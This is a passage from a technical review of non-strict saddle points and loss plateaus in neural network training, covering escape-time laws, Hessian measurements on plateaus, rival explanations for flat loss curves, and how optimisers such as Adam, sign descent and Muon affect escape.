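Let ρ be the first layer's gain for a signal in the direction of E[yx], and let λ be the overlap between the network's output and the linear part of the target. To leading order, ρ² grows at a rate proportional to λ, and λ grows at a rate at least proportional to ρ^(2r−2). A larger gain therefore makes the overlap grow faster, which in turn speeds up the gain's growth.

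Dividing the second rate by the first shows that λ² increases at least as fast as a constant times ρ^(2r), so λ is at least of order ρ^r once ρ is well above its starting value. Substituting this bound into the first rate shows that dρ/dt is at least a constant times Γρ^(r−1), the one-variable law for descent order r. A separate upper bound on the norms of the small layers rules out a faster escape.

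This argument holds only if λ is positive at the start. Rawal and DeWeese write that almost every draw of Gaussian weights satisfies their conditions, but half of all draws violate this one, because reversing the sign of the output layer reverses the sign of λ. When λ starts negative, the output first has to change sign. The flow's scaling near the saddle suggests that this multiplies the escape time by a constant without changing the exponent, but the theorem does not cover this case.

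### A numerical case

Consider a chain with one weight per layer, where the r small weights start equal, the others stay at 1 and Γ is 0.5. These are the times for the small weights to grow to 0.3, from the leading term of the equation:

| Small layers r | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 33 | 73 |
| 4 | 389 | 1,589 |
| 5 | 5,300 | 43,000 |
| 6 | 80,000 | 1.3 million |

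Halving ε adds 1.4 time units for two small layers but multiplies the time by about 16 for six. Doubling Γ halves every entry.

For r = 4, the loss has fallen by just 3% at the threshold, but the output reaches half its final size only about ten time units later.

### What the experiments tested

Rawal and DeWeese simulated gradient flow in tanh networks with r from 1 to 6. For each r, they set the theorem's one unknown constant from the escape time at the smallest ε, then predicted the escape times at the other values of ε. The median simulated times over 12 random initialisations were close to these predictions.

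This is a good test of the exponent, though the law becomes less accurate as ε approaches the threshold. For r = 4, the constant needed to match the observed times rose by about 10% as ε went from 12% to 60% of ϑ. The increase was almost identical for tanh, GELU and SiLU, which supports the claim that the choice of smooth activation matters little.

Simulations tested the factor 1/Γ separately. Γ is the length of a sum of vectors, so two features of the target can cancel. If the inputs have equal variance in all directions and the target contains two equally strong features at right angles, widening the angle between them to 170 degrees makes Γ about eight times smaller. Escape should then take about eight times as long, even though neither feature has become weaker. In the simulations, predictions from Γ were off by 0.8% on average, while predictions from three measures that ignored the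 angle between features were off by 38% to 49%.

The experiments also used MNIST and CIFAR-10 images as inputs, with either chosen functions of the images or centred class labels as targets. With a constant set on one MNIST run, the theory predicted the escape times in the other conditions, including CIFAR-10. The predictions also held under ordinary and stochastic gradient descent. These runs still used a single output and deliberately shrunken layers, so they confirm the theory on real inputs but do not show how often ordinary training starts this way.

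The theorem covers gradient flow on the squared loss up to the first escape, and it requires Γ to be positive. Parity targets, which Furman and colleagues used as examples of hard problems, violate this condition because the product of two or more random ±1 bits is uncorrelated with any single bit. Escape then depends on higher-order terms, and the theorem does not give an escape time.

### What the network has learned when it leaves

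While all signals are small, a smooth network is nearly linear, so one vector of input weights describes its behaviour at escape. Rawal and DeWeese prove that this vector points almost exactly along the correlation E[yx]. Because the network has one output, this correlation is a single vector and training learns a rank-one signal, whereas several outputs would give a matrix with several singular components. Even if the target contains several nonlinear features, their overlaps with the output grow together in fixed proportions. This result does not rule out later plateaus at which the network would learn the nonlinear remainder.

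E[yx] generally points in a different direction from the best linear fit. Suppose the target is x₁ + x₂, where the inputs are uncorrelated with variances 1 and 0.1. The best fit weights them equally, but E[yx] is (1, 0.1), so the network leaves the saddle with ten times as much weight on x₁ as on x₂. Growth along E[yx] alone can still remove up to 93% of the loss.

The loss of a ReLU network has no Taylor expansion at the origin, so Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, instead use the fact that multiplying all weights by a positive number c multiplies the output by c^L. Close to the origin, the loss is then approximately a constant plus a function that scales the same way. As in the blow-up of a smooth saddle, gradient flow separates into changes in the weight vector's direction and changes in its length. Once the direction settles, the length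 grows as in a linear network of the same depth, so the escape time is again of order ε^(−(L−2)) for L ≥ 3.

In a linear network, every layer has rank one along the fastest escape direction. Bantzis and colleagues prove a weaker version for deep ReLU networks. In layer ℓ, the share of the squared singular values that does not belong to the largest one is at most

8cℓ^(−½) / (1 − cℓ^(−½))

for ℓ > c², where c depends on the data and the escape speed. Deeper layers are thus closer to rank one, and their ReLUs also have less effect, because most of the signals reaching them are positive. The early layers can differ: for one small dataset, the fastest direction has a first matrix of rank two followed by matrices of rank one.

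The bound is weak at ordinary depths. A share cannot exceed one, so the bound is informative only for ℓ > 81c². The constant c depends on the ratio of the largest conceivable escape speed to the actual one. If that ratio is 2, c² is about 5.5 and the bound excludes nothing before layer 450. The theorem also applies only to the fastest escape direction, whereas gradient flow may settle on a slower one.

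### From saddle to saddle

After leaving the origin, a network with small initial weights often reaches another plateau. Jacot and colleagues prove that a deep linear network first leaves the origin along the same path as a network with one unit per hidden layer, up to rotations of the hidden layers. The narrow network converges to a critical point of its own loss, and in the wide network that point is a saddle unless a rank-one fit is already optimal.

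They conjecture that the pattern then repeats, with each saddle leading to another at which the network's matrix has higher rank. In one of their runs, a four-layer network of width 100 was trained to fill in the missing entries of a 10-by-10 matrix of rank 3, and the loss showed three plateaus. This kind of training is in effect a greedy search for a low-rank solution. When they trained networks to recover a 30-by-30 matrix of rank one from 20% of its entries, the test error approached zero with small initial weights, but with large ones it was no lower than the error from predicting zero everywhere.

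*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) explains these dynamics for several architectures by counting units, which may be hidden neurons, convolutional kernels or attention heads. A wide network can behave like a narrow one for two reasons. First, critical points of a narrow network reappear in wider ones, for example when hidden units are split. Second, gradient flow preserves certain relations between units. For example, two units with equal weights stay equal, and a unit with zero weights usually stays at zero. A network that leaves a saddle near a set of weights satisfying such relations follows that set to the next saddle, where it uses one more effective unit.

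Small random weights do not start exactly on such a set, so some mechanism must move them towards it. Zhang and colleagues identify two such mechanisms in two-layer models.

In linear networks, the stronger components grow faster than the weaker ones in all units at once. When the strongest component, with singular value s₁, reaches order one, a component with singular value s₂ is still of order ε^(1−s₂/s₁). For ε = 0.001, that is 0.03 if s₂ is half of s₁. If s₂ is 90% of s₁, it is 0.5, so there is hardly a separate plateau.

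In linear self-attention, a simplified attention layer without the softmax, different heads leave the saddle at different times. Each head's output is a product of its value, key and query weights, so near zero the weights grow roughly as dv/dt = v², and small initial differences between heads become large. If two heads start at 0.01 and 0.009, the second is still at 0.08 when the first reaches 1.

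The two mechanisms lead to different predictions, which simulations confirmed. Adding heads shortened the plateaus of linear attention because the largest starting values then lie closer together. Adding units to a linear network had little effect. Making all singular values equal removed every plateau of the linear network except the first, but only shortened those of linear attention.

Plateaus can also occur when training starts far from any saddle. Zhang and colleagues started linear networks from large, nearly low-rank weights. The loss fell at once and then levelled off, because the weights were close to a set that leads to a saddle. Conversely, small initial weights do not guarantee a sequence of saddles. A two-layer tanh network first develops rank-one weights, as a linear network does, but the weights of its units do not stay proportional to each other, so these networks probably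 don't move from saddle to saddle in general.

### Are the later saddles strict?

The answer depends on the architecture, and for deep nonlinear networks nobody has established it:

| Network, started from small weights | Saddle at zero | Later saddles on the path |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, two layers | strict | strict |
| Linear, L ≥ 3 layers | descent order L | non-strict, descent order L |
| Linear self-attention, one layer | descent order 3 | non-strict, descent order 3 |
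| ReLU, one hidden layer, one output | loss falls at second order | loss falls at second order |
| Deep ReLU, L ≥ 3 layers | loss falls at order L | unknown |

The classification of linear-network saddles resolves the two-layer case. In deeper linear networks, as ε goes to zero, the path starts at the origin, where the weights are balanced, so the later saddles at which the network has learned the largest components are non-strict. Jacot and colleagues also state that the flow can leave the rank-one saddle only along the flat directions of the Hessian, where the first L − 1 derivatives vanish.

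The later plateaus of a deep linear network can therefore be as long as the first. In a three-layer network that is already aligned with two components of strengths 2 and 1, and whose weights all start at 0.01, the first component emerges at about time 50. By then, the second component's weights have only doubled, to 0.02, and that component emerges only at about time 100. In a two-layer network with the same start, the second component's weights would have grown tenfold, to 0.1, by the time the first emerged.

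In linear self-attention, training visits saddles where some heads are active and the rest have weights near zero. An inactive head contributes to the output only at third order in its weights, so it adds nothing to the Hessian. If the active heads are at a minimum of the smaller network, no direction has negative curvature. But if the remaining errors correlate with what a new head could compute, the loss falls at third order, and the saddle is non-strict.

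No one has yet proved that deep networks visit the whole sequence of saddles during training. Jacot and colleagues name two obstacles to extending their analysis past the first path. First, the flow might approach the next saddle along an exceptional direction from which it does not escape as expected, though a little added noise would solve this. Second, the Hessian at that saddle is no longer zero, so their analysis of the origin does not carry over directly. Bantzis and colleagues also only conjecture that deep ReLU networks visit a sequence of saddles with increasing "bottleneck rank", the smallest number of intermediate values through which the network's function can pass.

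According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), formal results exist for certain linear networks and for two-layer nonlinear networks on specific training data. The paper describes saddle-to-saddle behaviour throughout training as an open problem, especially for deeper networks.

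## Do non-strict saddles cause the plateaus seen in ordinary training?

Nobody has yet traced a plateau in ordinary training, with standard initial weights and a standard optimiser, to a non-strict saddle. Most Hessian measurements made during or after training have found negative eigenvalues, which fits strict saddles better, but few of them established that the weights were near a critical point. The question remains open partly because a non-strict saddle is hard to recognise from the weights reached during training.

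### What would have to be shown

A non-strict saddle can cause a plateau only if the weights stay close to a critical point during the plateau, that point is not a minimum, and its Hessian has no negative eigenvalue, none of which can be inferred from a flat loss curve alone.

A gradient can be small even when no critical point is near. The function e^(−x) flattens as x grows but has no critical point. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, can behave the same way. Once a classifier labels every training example correctly, scaling up its last layer always lowers the loss further.

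Zero eigenvalues are weak evidence too, because minima also have them. With the squared loss, the Hessian at a perfect fit is a sum of rank-one matrices, one for each output on each training example. So if a one-output network with a million weights fits 10,000 examples perfectly, its Hessian has at least 990,000 zero eigenvalues. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (2016) computed the exact Hessian of small ReLU networks trained on 1,000 MNIST images. The Hessian was extremely singular after training, and more so in networks with more hidden units.

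The Hessian can have small negative eigenvalues at points near a minimum. The function x²(2 + cos y) has its minimum of zero everywhere on the line x = 0, but at (0.1, 0) its curvature in the y direction is −0.01. *How noise affects the Hessian spectrum in overparameterized neural networks* (2019) attributes the negative eigenvalues left at the end of training to an effect of this kind. It predicts that their sum is proportional to the training loss, and its measurements agree with that prediction.

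Small negative Hessian eigenvalues also appear near a non-strict saddle. If the loss falls by x^k/k at distance x along the escape path, the curvature there is −(k − 1)x^(k−2). For k = 4, this is about −0.005 at a distance of 0.04, and it reaches zero only at the saddle. A single measurement of −0.005 therefore fits a weak strict saddle and a non-strict one equally well. To tell them apart, one would have to follow the eigenvalue towards the saddle and see whether it levels off at a negative value or goes to zero.

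Numerical error makes it hard to distinguish a slightly negative Hessian eigenvalue from zero. The Hessian of a large network is too big to store, so researchers compute its products with chosen vectors instead, for example by comparing the gradients at two nearby points. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, put the typical error of such a product at about 0.00001 in 32-bit arithmetic and 0.01 in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in large models. The bfloat16 error could easily hide an eigenvalue of −0.005.

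### Searches that stop where there is no critical point

The direct approach would be to start from the plateau and search for the nearest critical point, but Newton-type searches can settle at what Frye and colleagues call gradient-flat points, where the gradient g is non-zero but lies in the null space of the Hessian H. Many of these searches use ½‖g‖² to measure progress, and the gradient of that quantity, Hg, is zero at gradient-flat points as well as at critical points.

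Their example is the function

¼x⁴ − 3x² + 9x + 0.9y⁴ + 5y² + 40

The function's only critical point is the minimum at (−3, 0). Some of the searches converged to (√2, 0), where the curvature in the x direction is zero but the gradient is about (3.34, 0), so gradient descent would pass straight through this point.

They then ran 100 searches on the loss of a small autoencoder for MNIST images shrunk to 4 by 4 pixels. After 500 steps, 14 searches had a squared gradient below 10⁻¹⁰, their cut-off for a likely critical point. Another 28 were at gradient-flat points, and the remaining 58 were at neither. In 99 of the 100 searches, at least half of the gradient lay in the null space at some step. One search stopped at a squared gradient of 0.00002. That was lower than any value ordinary training reached on the same loss, but still five orders of magnitude above the cut-off.

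Earlier studies used looser standards for treating a point as critical. In 2017, Jeffrey Pennington and Yasaman Bahri accepted squared gradient norms of up to 10⁻⁶, a threshold that many gradient-flat points would meet. The optimiser that Dauphin and colleagues designed to avoid saddles seems to have stopped at a gradient norm of about 1. These figures add to the doubts about the relation both studies reported between loss and negative curvature.

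Frye and colleagues suggest that some saddles of network losses may be non-strict, because they found singular Hessians where the gradient was very small. But strict saddles can also have singular Hessians. The likely critical points in the autoencoder experiment had a few negative eigenvalues, which is evidence that they were strict. The loss at these points equalled that of a network with all weights zero, so they may belong to the family of saddles around the origin, which can include strict and non-strict saddles.

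### Measurements from 2017 to 2022

The boldest early claim was that networks finish training at highly degenerate saddles. Sankar and Balasubramanian (2017), in *Are Saddles Good Enough for Deep Learning?*, computed all the eigenvalues for networks with 25 hidden ReLU units. These are their averages over eight runs with momentum, a method that adds part of the previous step to each new one:

| Training data | Weights | Positive | Negative | Zero |
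|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST images | 19,885 | 15,877 | 2,383 | 1,620 |
| CIFAR-10, as features from a larger network | 6,685 | 6,063 | 410 | 208 |

If these points are saddles, their negative eigenvalues make them strict. Sankar and Balasubramanian take "strict" to rule out zero eigenvalues, and so wrongly conclude that the theory of strict saddles does not apply to such networks.

Most of the zero eigenvalues on MNIST come from pixels that are black in every image, because the weights leading from those pixels have no effect on the loss. MNIST has about 65 such pixels, and the network has 25 hidden units, so there are about 1,625 of these weights. That is almost exactly the number of zero eigenvalues that the paper reports for several optimisers and initialisations.

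It is also doubtful that the runs had reached critical points. They stopped once the error changed by less than a small tolerance between epochs, and the paper does not report gradient norms. *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks* (2017) gives a more cautious interpretation of similar results. The negative eigenvalues left after its training runs were orders of magnitude smaller than the large positive ones, and it presents them as a sign that training had not yet found a minimum.

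Alain, Le Roux and Manzagol (2019), in *Negative eigenvalues of the Hessian in deep neural networks*, trained LeNet, a small convolutional network with 3.3 million weights, on MNIST. At various steps during training, rather than at its end, they computed the Hessian's most extreme eigenvalues and searched along each eigenvector for the lowest loss. The loss fell most along directions of negative curvature, though the far more numerous directions of positive curvature offered a larger total reduction. The reduction available along negative curvature stayed about the same throughout training, so the optimiser apparently made little use of it.

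A quadratic approximation of the loss also failed within a short distance along the direction with the most negative eigenvalue, and the best step length had no clear relation to that eigenvalue. Alain and colleagues suggest that optimisers may need the third derivative there. Their method could detect strong negative curvature, but it left out more than 99.99% of the eigenvalues, all of them close to zero, so it could not have identified a non-strict saddle.

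A network can also be at a saddle of the loss on one class. Rangwani, Aithal and colleagues (2022), in *Escaping Saddle Points for Effective Generalization on Class-Imbalanced Data*, trained an image classifier on a version of CIFAR-10 with 5,000 images of one class and 83 of another. The Hessian of the average loss looked like that of a minimum. The Hessian for the rare class alone had many negative eigenvalues, some of them large, while that class's gradient was small. Both can be true because 83 images contribute little to the average, so a step that lowers their loss may raise the overall loss. If the network is at a saddle of the rare class's loss, that saddle is strict, but it need not be a saddle of the loss that training minimises.

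### Language models have negative curvature too

In 2026, Granziol and Juarev estimated the Hessian spectrum of OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion weights and found very large negative eigenvalues. The estimate is rough because they used only ten steps of the Lanczos method, which reconstructs a spectrum from repeated products with the Hessian. They measured a finished model, on Wikipedia text that may differ from its training data, so the result does not describe plateaus during training.

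In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) measured the Hessian's eigenvalues for a language model with 150 million weights at 10%, 50% and 100% of its training on 3 billion tokens (short pieces of text). They used 1,200 Lanczos steps, enough to resolve eigenvalues about a million times smaller than the largest, and again found negative eigenvalues.

Adam rescales each weight's step, which changes the curvatures that matter. After this rescaling, the negative eigenvalues were as large in magnitude as the positive ones with a batch size of 64, and much larger with 1,024. Their eigenvectors lay almost entirely in one type of layer. Meterez and colleagues suspect that some hidden units in those layers are almost never active, so Adam divides by numbers close to zero when it updates their weights. The model had strong negative curvature during training, but the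 checkpoints were not chosen to fall on a plateau.

### Transformers that stall and then learn suddenly

Small transformers offer a cleaner test, because their plateaus are long and easy to reproduce. In a transformer, attention determines how much each position in a sequence draws on the others, and the attention map is the table of these amounts. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on sequences of 16 random numbers. The first output had to copy the first number, and each later output had to be the sum, modulo 17, of two neighbouring numbers. They found similar plateaus in other tasks, including multi-digit addition and counting how often each symbol occurs.

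During the plateau, the model got the first output right and then mostly repeated itself. Within about 50 steps, roughly 80% of its outputs were identical to the next one. The internal vectors for different positions became nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95. Gopalani and Hu also found repetition and near-parallel vectors early in the training of Pythia and OLMo, two families of open language models.

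Attention was the bottleneck. The share of attention on the correct positions rose steadily between steps 50 and 150, while the loss hardly moved. Multiplying the attention on those positions by ten from the start sped up training, and multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 lengthened the plateau. When Gopalani and Hu fixed the attention weights and embeddings at their final values and retrained the rest, they saw no significant plateau. Fixing the feed-forward layer at its final values instead did not help.

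These experiments identify what the model learns slowly, but they do not identify a saddle. Gopalani and Hu explain the plateau through attention and internal vectors rather than critical points, and they leave open why attention is learned slowly. Steady progress under a flat loss is compatible with either a strict or a non-strict saddle. At descent order 4, for example, when the weights are a third of the way along the escape path, the loss has fallen by only 1/81 of its eventual drop.

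*Focus and Dilution* (2026) offers one reason why attention is slow to learn, although only for small initial weights. It shows that the weights outside the attention map first grow exponentially, over a time of order ln(1/ε), while the weights that set the attention map stay at order ε because the linear term in their equations vanishes at the origin. The origin is thus a strict saddle in this model, but the attention-map weights start out along its flat directions. The paper explains the later stages by passages near further saddles, which it also analyses through their linear terms. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) also describes saddle-to-saddle dynamics, in a controlled task where some earlier positions matter more than others.

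*Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) proves that a simplified transformer that predicts each token from the few before it has a very small gradient at weights where it uses too few of them. The gradient goes to zero only as the text length and the weights both grow without limit, so the theorem does not show that there is a critical point at any finite weights. The bound on the gradient also does not determine the signs of the Hessian's eigenvalues.

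### A Hessian measured on the plateau itself

*Marginals Before Conditionals* (Sahasrabudhe, 2026) provides the most direct measurement so far. In its task, each six-character string has K possible answers, and a two-character selector determines which is correct. A four-layer transformer with about 600,000 weights soon learned to treat all K answers as equally likely, which gives a loss of ln K. The loss stayed there for thousands of steps before the model learned to use the selector.

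At one checkpoint on the plateau for K = 20, the largest eigenvalue was about 2.8 and the smallest about −0.005. After training, the smallest was about 0.0001. The smallest eigenvalue on the plateau stayed negative when Sahasrabudhe varied the number of examples and iterations used to estimate it. The estimation method, power iteration, needs far more than the 50 iterations used in the main measurements to separate −0.005 from many eigenvalues near zero. But if the estimate is the curvature along the last vector tried, as is usual, the true minimum is at least as negative as the estimate.

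Sahasrabudhe interprets the plateau as a weak strict saddle, which is the natural reading, but the measurements do not exclude a non-strict saddle nearby. The ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the size of the smallest averaged 12,100 over the plateau, compared with 560 at the checkpoint above, so the smallest eigenvalue was probably much closer to zero at other times. The paper does not report whether that eigenvalue levelled off at a negative value or approached zero as the weights neared a critical point.

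The eigenvalue also does not predict the plateau's length. At the run's step size of 0.001, plain gradient descent would take 200,000 steps to multiply its distance from such a saddle by e (about 2.7), but the plateau lasted about 4,000 steps. The run used AdamW, a variant of Adam, so the rescaled curvature matters more than the raw curvature.

Raising the step size from 0.0003 to 0.002 lengthened the plateau from 2,100 steps to 7,550, whereas larger steps should shorten an escape along a smooth downhill path. Sahasrabudhe attributes this to sampling noise, which grows with the step size and may act mostly along sharply curved directions that don't lead off the plateau. Successive movements of the weights had nearly unrelated directions on the plateau and became aligned only when the loss dropped. This explanation is plausible, but Sahasrabudhe did not measure the direction of the noise,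 and most results come from single runs on a task where repeated runs varied widely.

Maleknia and Sato studied a much smaller network, with two tanh units. They report two unstable directions along the plateau and usually only one near the best solutions. Unstable directions correspond to negative curvature in the loss, so this plateau also looks more like a strict saddle than a non-strict one.

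### Rival explanations

Several other causes can produce the same flat curve, and they differ in what a careful measurement would find:

| Cause | Critical point nearby? | Lowest curvature |
|---|---|---|
| Non-strict saddle | yes | fades to zero towards the saddle |
| Weak strict saddle | yes | levels off at a small negative value |
| Flat valley | yes, minima | zero on the valley floor, sometimes slightly negative above it |
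| Poor conditioning | not necessarily | may be positive everywhere |
| Long gentle slope | no | can have either sign |

Softmax attention can create gentle slopes, because its gradient nearly vanishes when attention falls almost entirely on one position. Gopalani and Hu used attention without softmax in their main experiments to rule this out, and the plateau remained. In a flat valley, the weights may drift at random until they reach a way out, as Fukumizu and Amari proposed for networks with duplicated units. The unrelated movements in Sahasrabudhe's runs would fit such a drift, but the negative curvature fits less well.

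Some plateaus may have no single cause. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, notes that a sharp drop in the loss can come from many attention heads that each change gradually. It also describes the link between specialised heads and saddle-to-saddle dynamics as not yet fully established in realistic transformers.

Poor conditioning means that the loss curves far more in some directions than in others. The largest curvature λ limits the step size of gradient descent to about 2/λ. In a direction a million times flatter, each step then removes at most two millionths of the remaining distance to the minimum, so halving that distance takes at least about 350,000 steps. Meterez and colleagues found a very wide spread of curvatures in their language model, with eigenvalues falling roughly as a power of their rank.

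They also tested whether such a landscape is enough to explain training. At each checkpoint they replaced the loss with a quadratic approximation that had no negative curvature, and trained on that. Starting 90% of the way through the run, this predicted the fall in the true loss to within 10% for a further 8% to 10% of the run. Slow progress late in training can therefore occur without a saddle. Starting 10% of the way through, the approximation failed almost at once, so poor conditioning in a fixed convex quadratic cannot explain the early part of training, when abrupt learning often occurs.

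## Which changes to the optimiser or the network shorten the stall?

Near a saddle of descent order k, the gradient shrinks like the (k − 1)-th power of the distance to the saddle, and the steps of gradient descent shrink with it. Noise can move the weights away without help from the gradient, and a normalised step keeps its length however small the gradient is. Training can also start further from the saddle, or use an objective that curves downward there. Each of these changes removes the power-law wait in simple models, but all have drawbacks, and there is less evidence from full-sized networks.

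### Noise of constant strength

Suppose random kicks of constant strength act on gradient flow along the escape path:

dx = x^(k−1) dt + √(2T) dB

Here B is Brownian motion, the continuous limit of a random walk, and T sets the strength of the noise. If the gradient used in gradient descent has an independent error of standard deviation s in each direction, T is ηs²/2.

The noise alone needs a time of about x²/T to spread the weights over a distance x. The slope needs about 1/x^(k−2) to carry them away from x. Noise is faster close to the saddle and the slope is faster further out. The two times are equal at x = T^(1/k), where both are

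T^(−(k−2)/k)

The whole wait is of this order. If training starts closer to the saddle than T^(1/k), the starting offset no longer matters. For k = 2 the wait grows only like ln(1/T). These are the times for higher orders, up to a constant factor in the columns with noise:

| Descent order k | No noise, start at 0.001 | T = 10⁻⁸ | T = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 999 | 460 | 100 |
| 4 | 500,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
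| 5 | 333 million | 63,000 | 4,000 |

Constant noise also keeps gradient descent from getting stuck permanently. On the rising side of x³, gradient descent converges to the saddle, but noise pushes it across after a time of order T^(−1/3). A single kick is less effective. Perturbed gradient descent, for example, kicks the weights once and then waits, so escape after a kick of size r still takes a time of order r^(−(k−2)).

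But the noise continues at the end of training, when it raises the loss at the minimum by about T/2 for each direction of positive curvature. With a million such directions and T = 10⁻⁶, the loss stays about 0.5 above its minimum value until the noise fades.

### Why minibatch noise can vanish at the saddle

Stochastic gradient descent has its own noise, but the strength of that noise depends on the weights. In the three-weight chain, an example with input x and target y has the derivative −(y − w₁w₂w₃x)x · w₂w₃ with respect to w₁. At the origin, this derivative and those with respect to w₂ and w₃ are zero for every example, so no minibatch can move the weights.

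*Type-II Saddles and Probabilistic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls a saddle Type-II if every example's gradient is zero along all directions of zero or negative curvature. It proves that if a network's activation function is smooth at zero and outputs zero there, setting all the weights to zero gives either a local minimum or a Type-II saddle, for any data and loss.

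Close to a Type-II saddle, minibatch noise shrinks along with the gradient. In a chain of k equal weights w, one step changes w by about ηc·w^(k−1), where c = xy varies from batch to batch. For k ≥ 3, each step therefore lowers 1/w^(k−2) by about (k − 2)ηc. Over thousands of steps the variations in c average out, so the noise barely shortens the stall.

At a strict saddle the same kind of noise can even prevent escape. Suppose each step multiplies the distance from the saddle by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average factor is 1.05, so the mean distance grows. But a typical run gets both factors equally often, and each pair multiplies the distance by 0.9. Almost every run therefore approaches the saddle, while a few move far enough away to raise the mean.

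Ziyin and colleagues prove a general version for motion along one direction, in which the curvature h differs between examples. To first order in the distance, stochastic gradient descent converges in probability to the saddle exactly when the average of log|1 − ηh| is negative. (Convergence in probability means that the chance of being further away than any fixed distance goes to zero.) For small steps the condition is approximately

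η > −2E[h] / E[h²]

where E denotes the average over examples. A strict saddle has E[h] < 0, so it attracts if the step size is large enough compared with the ratio of signal to noise. The avoidance theorems for stochastic gradient descent do not contradict this, because they assume either noise in every direction or shrinking steps.

The formula also implies that some non-strict saddles attract at every sufficiently small step size, because the threshold is zero when E[h] is zero but h varies between examples. This happens at zero weights in a network with one tanh unit if the target is uncorrelated with x but correlated with x³. With three or more layers, h is zero at the origin for every example, so the first-order theory doesn't determine whether the origin attracts.

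In an experiment with a ReLU network, runs immediately began to leave a saddle with persistent noise, but left a Type-II saddle made from duplicated units only after a delay. Ziyin and colleagues also trained ResNet-18, an image classifier with 11 million weights, on CIFAR-10 with some labels replaced at random. With strong label noise and large steps, many weights in its convolutional layers collapsed to zero. Larger batches or smaller steps weaken this attraction to zero, but they require more computation and do not remove the power-law wait.

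### Steps of fixed length

If every step has length η regardless of the gradient, the weights travel from δ to 1 in (1 − δ)/η steps. This number does not depend on the descent order, so the power law no longer applies. Sign descent takes steps of fixed length on the scalar chain because it uses only the sign of each derivative.

In *Never Saddle for Reparameterized Steepest Descent as Mirror Flow*, Jacobs, Zhou and Burkholz (2026) compare gradient flow and sign flow on products of L weights. If the weights are equal in size, a small product p grows at a rate proportional to p^(2(L−1)/L) under gradient flow and p^((L−1)/L) under sign flow. For four layers, the exponents are 1.5 and 0.75. Because the sign-flow exponent is below one, the time p takes to reach a fixed size stays bounded however small p is at the start.

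Adam comes close to sign descent because it divides by the size of recent gradients. To prevent division by zero, it adds a small constant κ, usually 10⁻⁸, to that size. Without the averaging over past steps, a gradient g > 0 gives a step of length ηg/(g + κ). Escape from a saddle of order k then takes about

(1 − δ)/η + (κ/η) · (δ^(−(k−2)) − 1)/(k − 2)

steps. The second term is the wait of plain gradient descent with step size η/κ, so the power law returns once the gradient falls below κ. For a start at 0.01 and η = 0.001, the numbers of steps are:

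| Descent order k | Gradient descent | Fixed-length steps | Adam with κ = 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 million | 990 | 990 |
| 6 | 25 billion | 990 | 1,240 |
| 8 | 170 trillion | 990 | 1.7 million |

Lowering κ, or multiplying the loss by a large constant, postpones the problem to higher orders.

Adam does better in this model than in the experiment by Achour and colleagues, where it lingered near a non-strict saddle of order 5. A likely reason is that Adam normalises the gradient of each weight separately. One weight can contribute to both a component that the network has already learned and one that it has not. The learned component can then supply most of that weight's gradient, and so set the denominator, while the signal that leads off the saddle stays tiny. The scalar chain cannot reproduce this effect because it has only one component.

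Fixed-length steps do not shrink near the minimum, so the weights overshoot and oscillate unless the step size falls.

### Deep networks with standard initial weights

Deep networks can start on a plateau even with standard initial weights. *Vanishing Curvature and the Power of Adaptive Methods* (Orvieto, Kohler and colleagues, 2021) analyses chains of L weights drawn uniformly between −√3 and √3, a range that keeps the mean square of their product at 1. Rare, very large products account for that average, while a typical product shrinks like 0.64^L, to about 3 × 10⁻¹³ for 64 layers.

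The gradient and the off-diagonal entries of the Hessian shrink at the same rate, while the diagonal entries shrink at the square of that rate. The eigenvalues have the same sum as the diagonal entries, so the Hessian must have eigenvalues of both signs. Training therefore starts at a point where the negative curvature is extremely weak. This point is more like the neighbourhood of a weak strict saddle than an exact non-strict saddle.

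Making the network wide enough prevents this. Orvieto and colleagues prove that standard initialisation keeps typical signals stable in linear and ReLU networks if the width grows in proportion to the depth. They also trained 128-layer ReLU networks on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images. Stochastic gradient descent struggled to leave the plateau when each layer had 32 units, but trained the network successfully when each had 128.

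RMSprop, which divides by recent gradient sizes as Adam does but has no momentum, also trained the narrow network. It trained a 500-layer convolutional network without normalisation layers or residual connections too, although that network overfitted heavily. On the scalar chain, the number of steps RMSprop needed did not depend on depth. Adding noise to gradient descent also helped on the chain, but noisy gradient descent remained orders of magnitude slower than RMSprop at every noise level and stable step size.

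Evidence from fine-tuning is harder to interpret. Jacobs and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. With small steps, stochastic gradient descent reached 19% accuracy and Adam reached 95%. They attribute the difference to Adam escaping saddles better. But stochastic gradient descent reached 94% with a larger, tuned step size, so it may have moved too little in the first run. On a dataset of flower images a gap remained, with stochastic gradient descent at 62% and Adam at 81%. After the small-step CIFAR-10 run, the Hessian had more and stronger negative eigenvalues with stochastic gradient descent than with Adam, so any saddle nearby was more likely strict than non-strict.

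### Muon

Muon, a 2024 optimiser that developers have since used to train large models such as DeepSeek-V4, normalises the update to a whole weight matrix at once. Every gradient matrix G has a singular value decomposition USVᵀ, where the columns of U are directions at right angles to each other, as are the columns of V, and the diagonal matrix S holds their strengths. Muon sets all non-zero strengths to one, which is called orthogonalisation, and steps along −UVᵀ.

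For example, if the gradient is the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 0.001, gradient descent moves the second component a thousand times less than the first, while Muon moves both equally. Unlike Adam, Muon also does this in any rotated basis. It should therefore handle the mixture of learned and unlearned components better.

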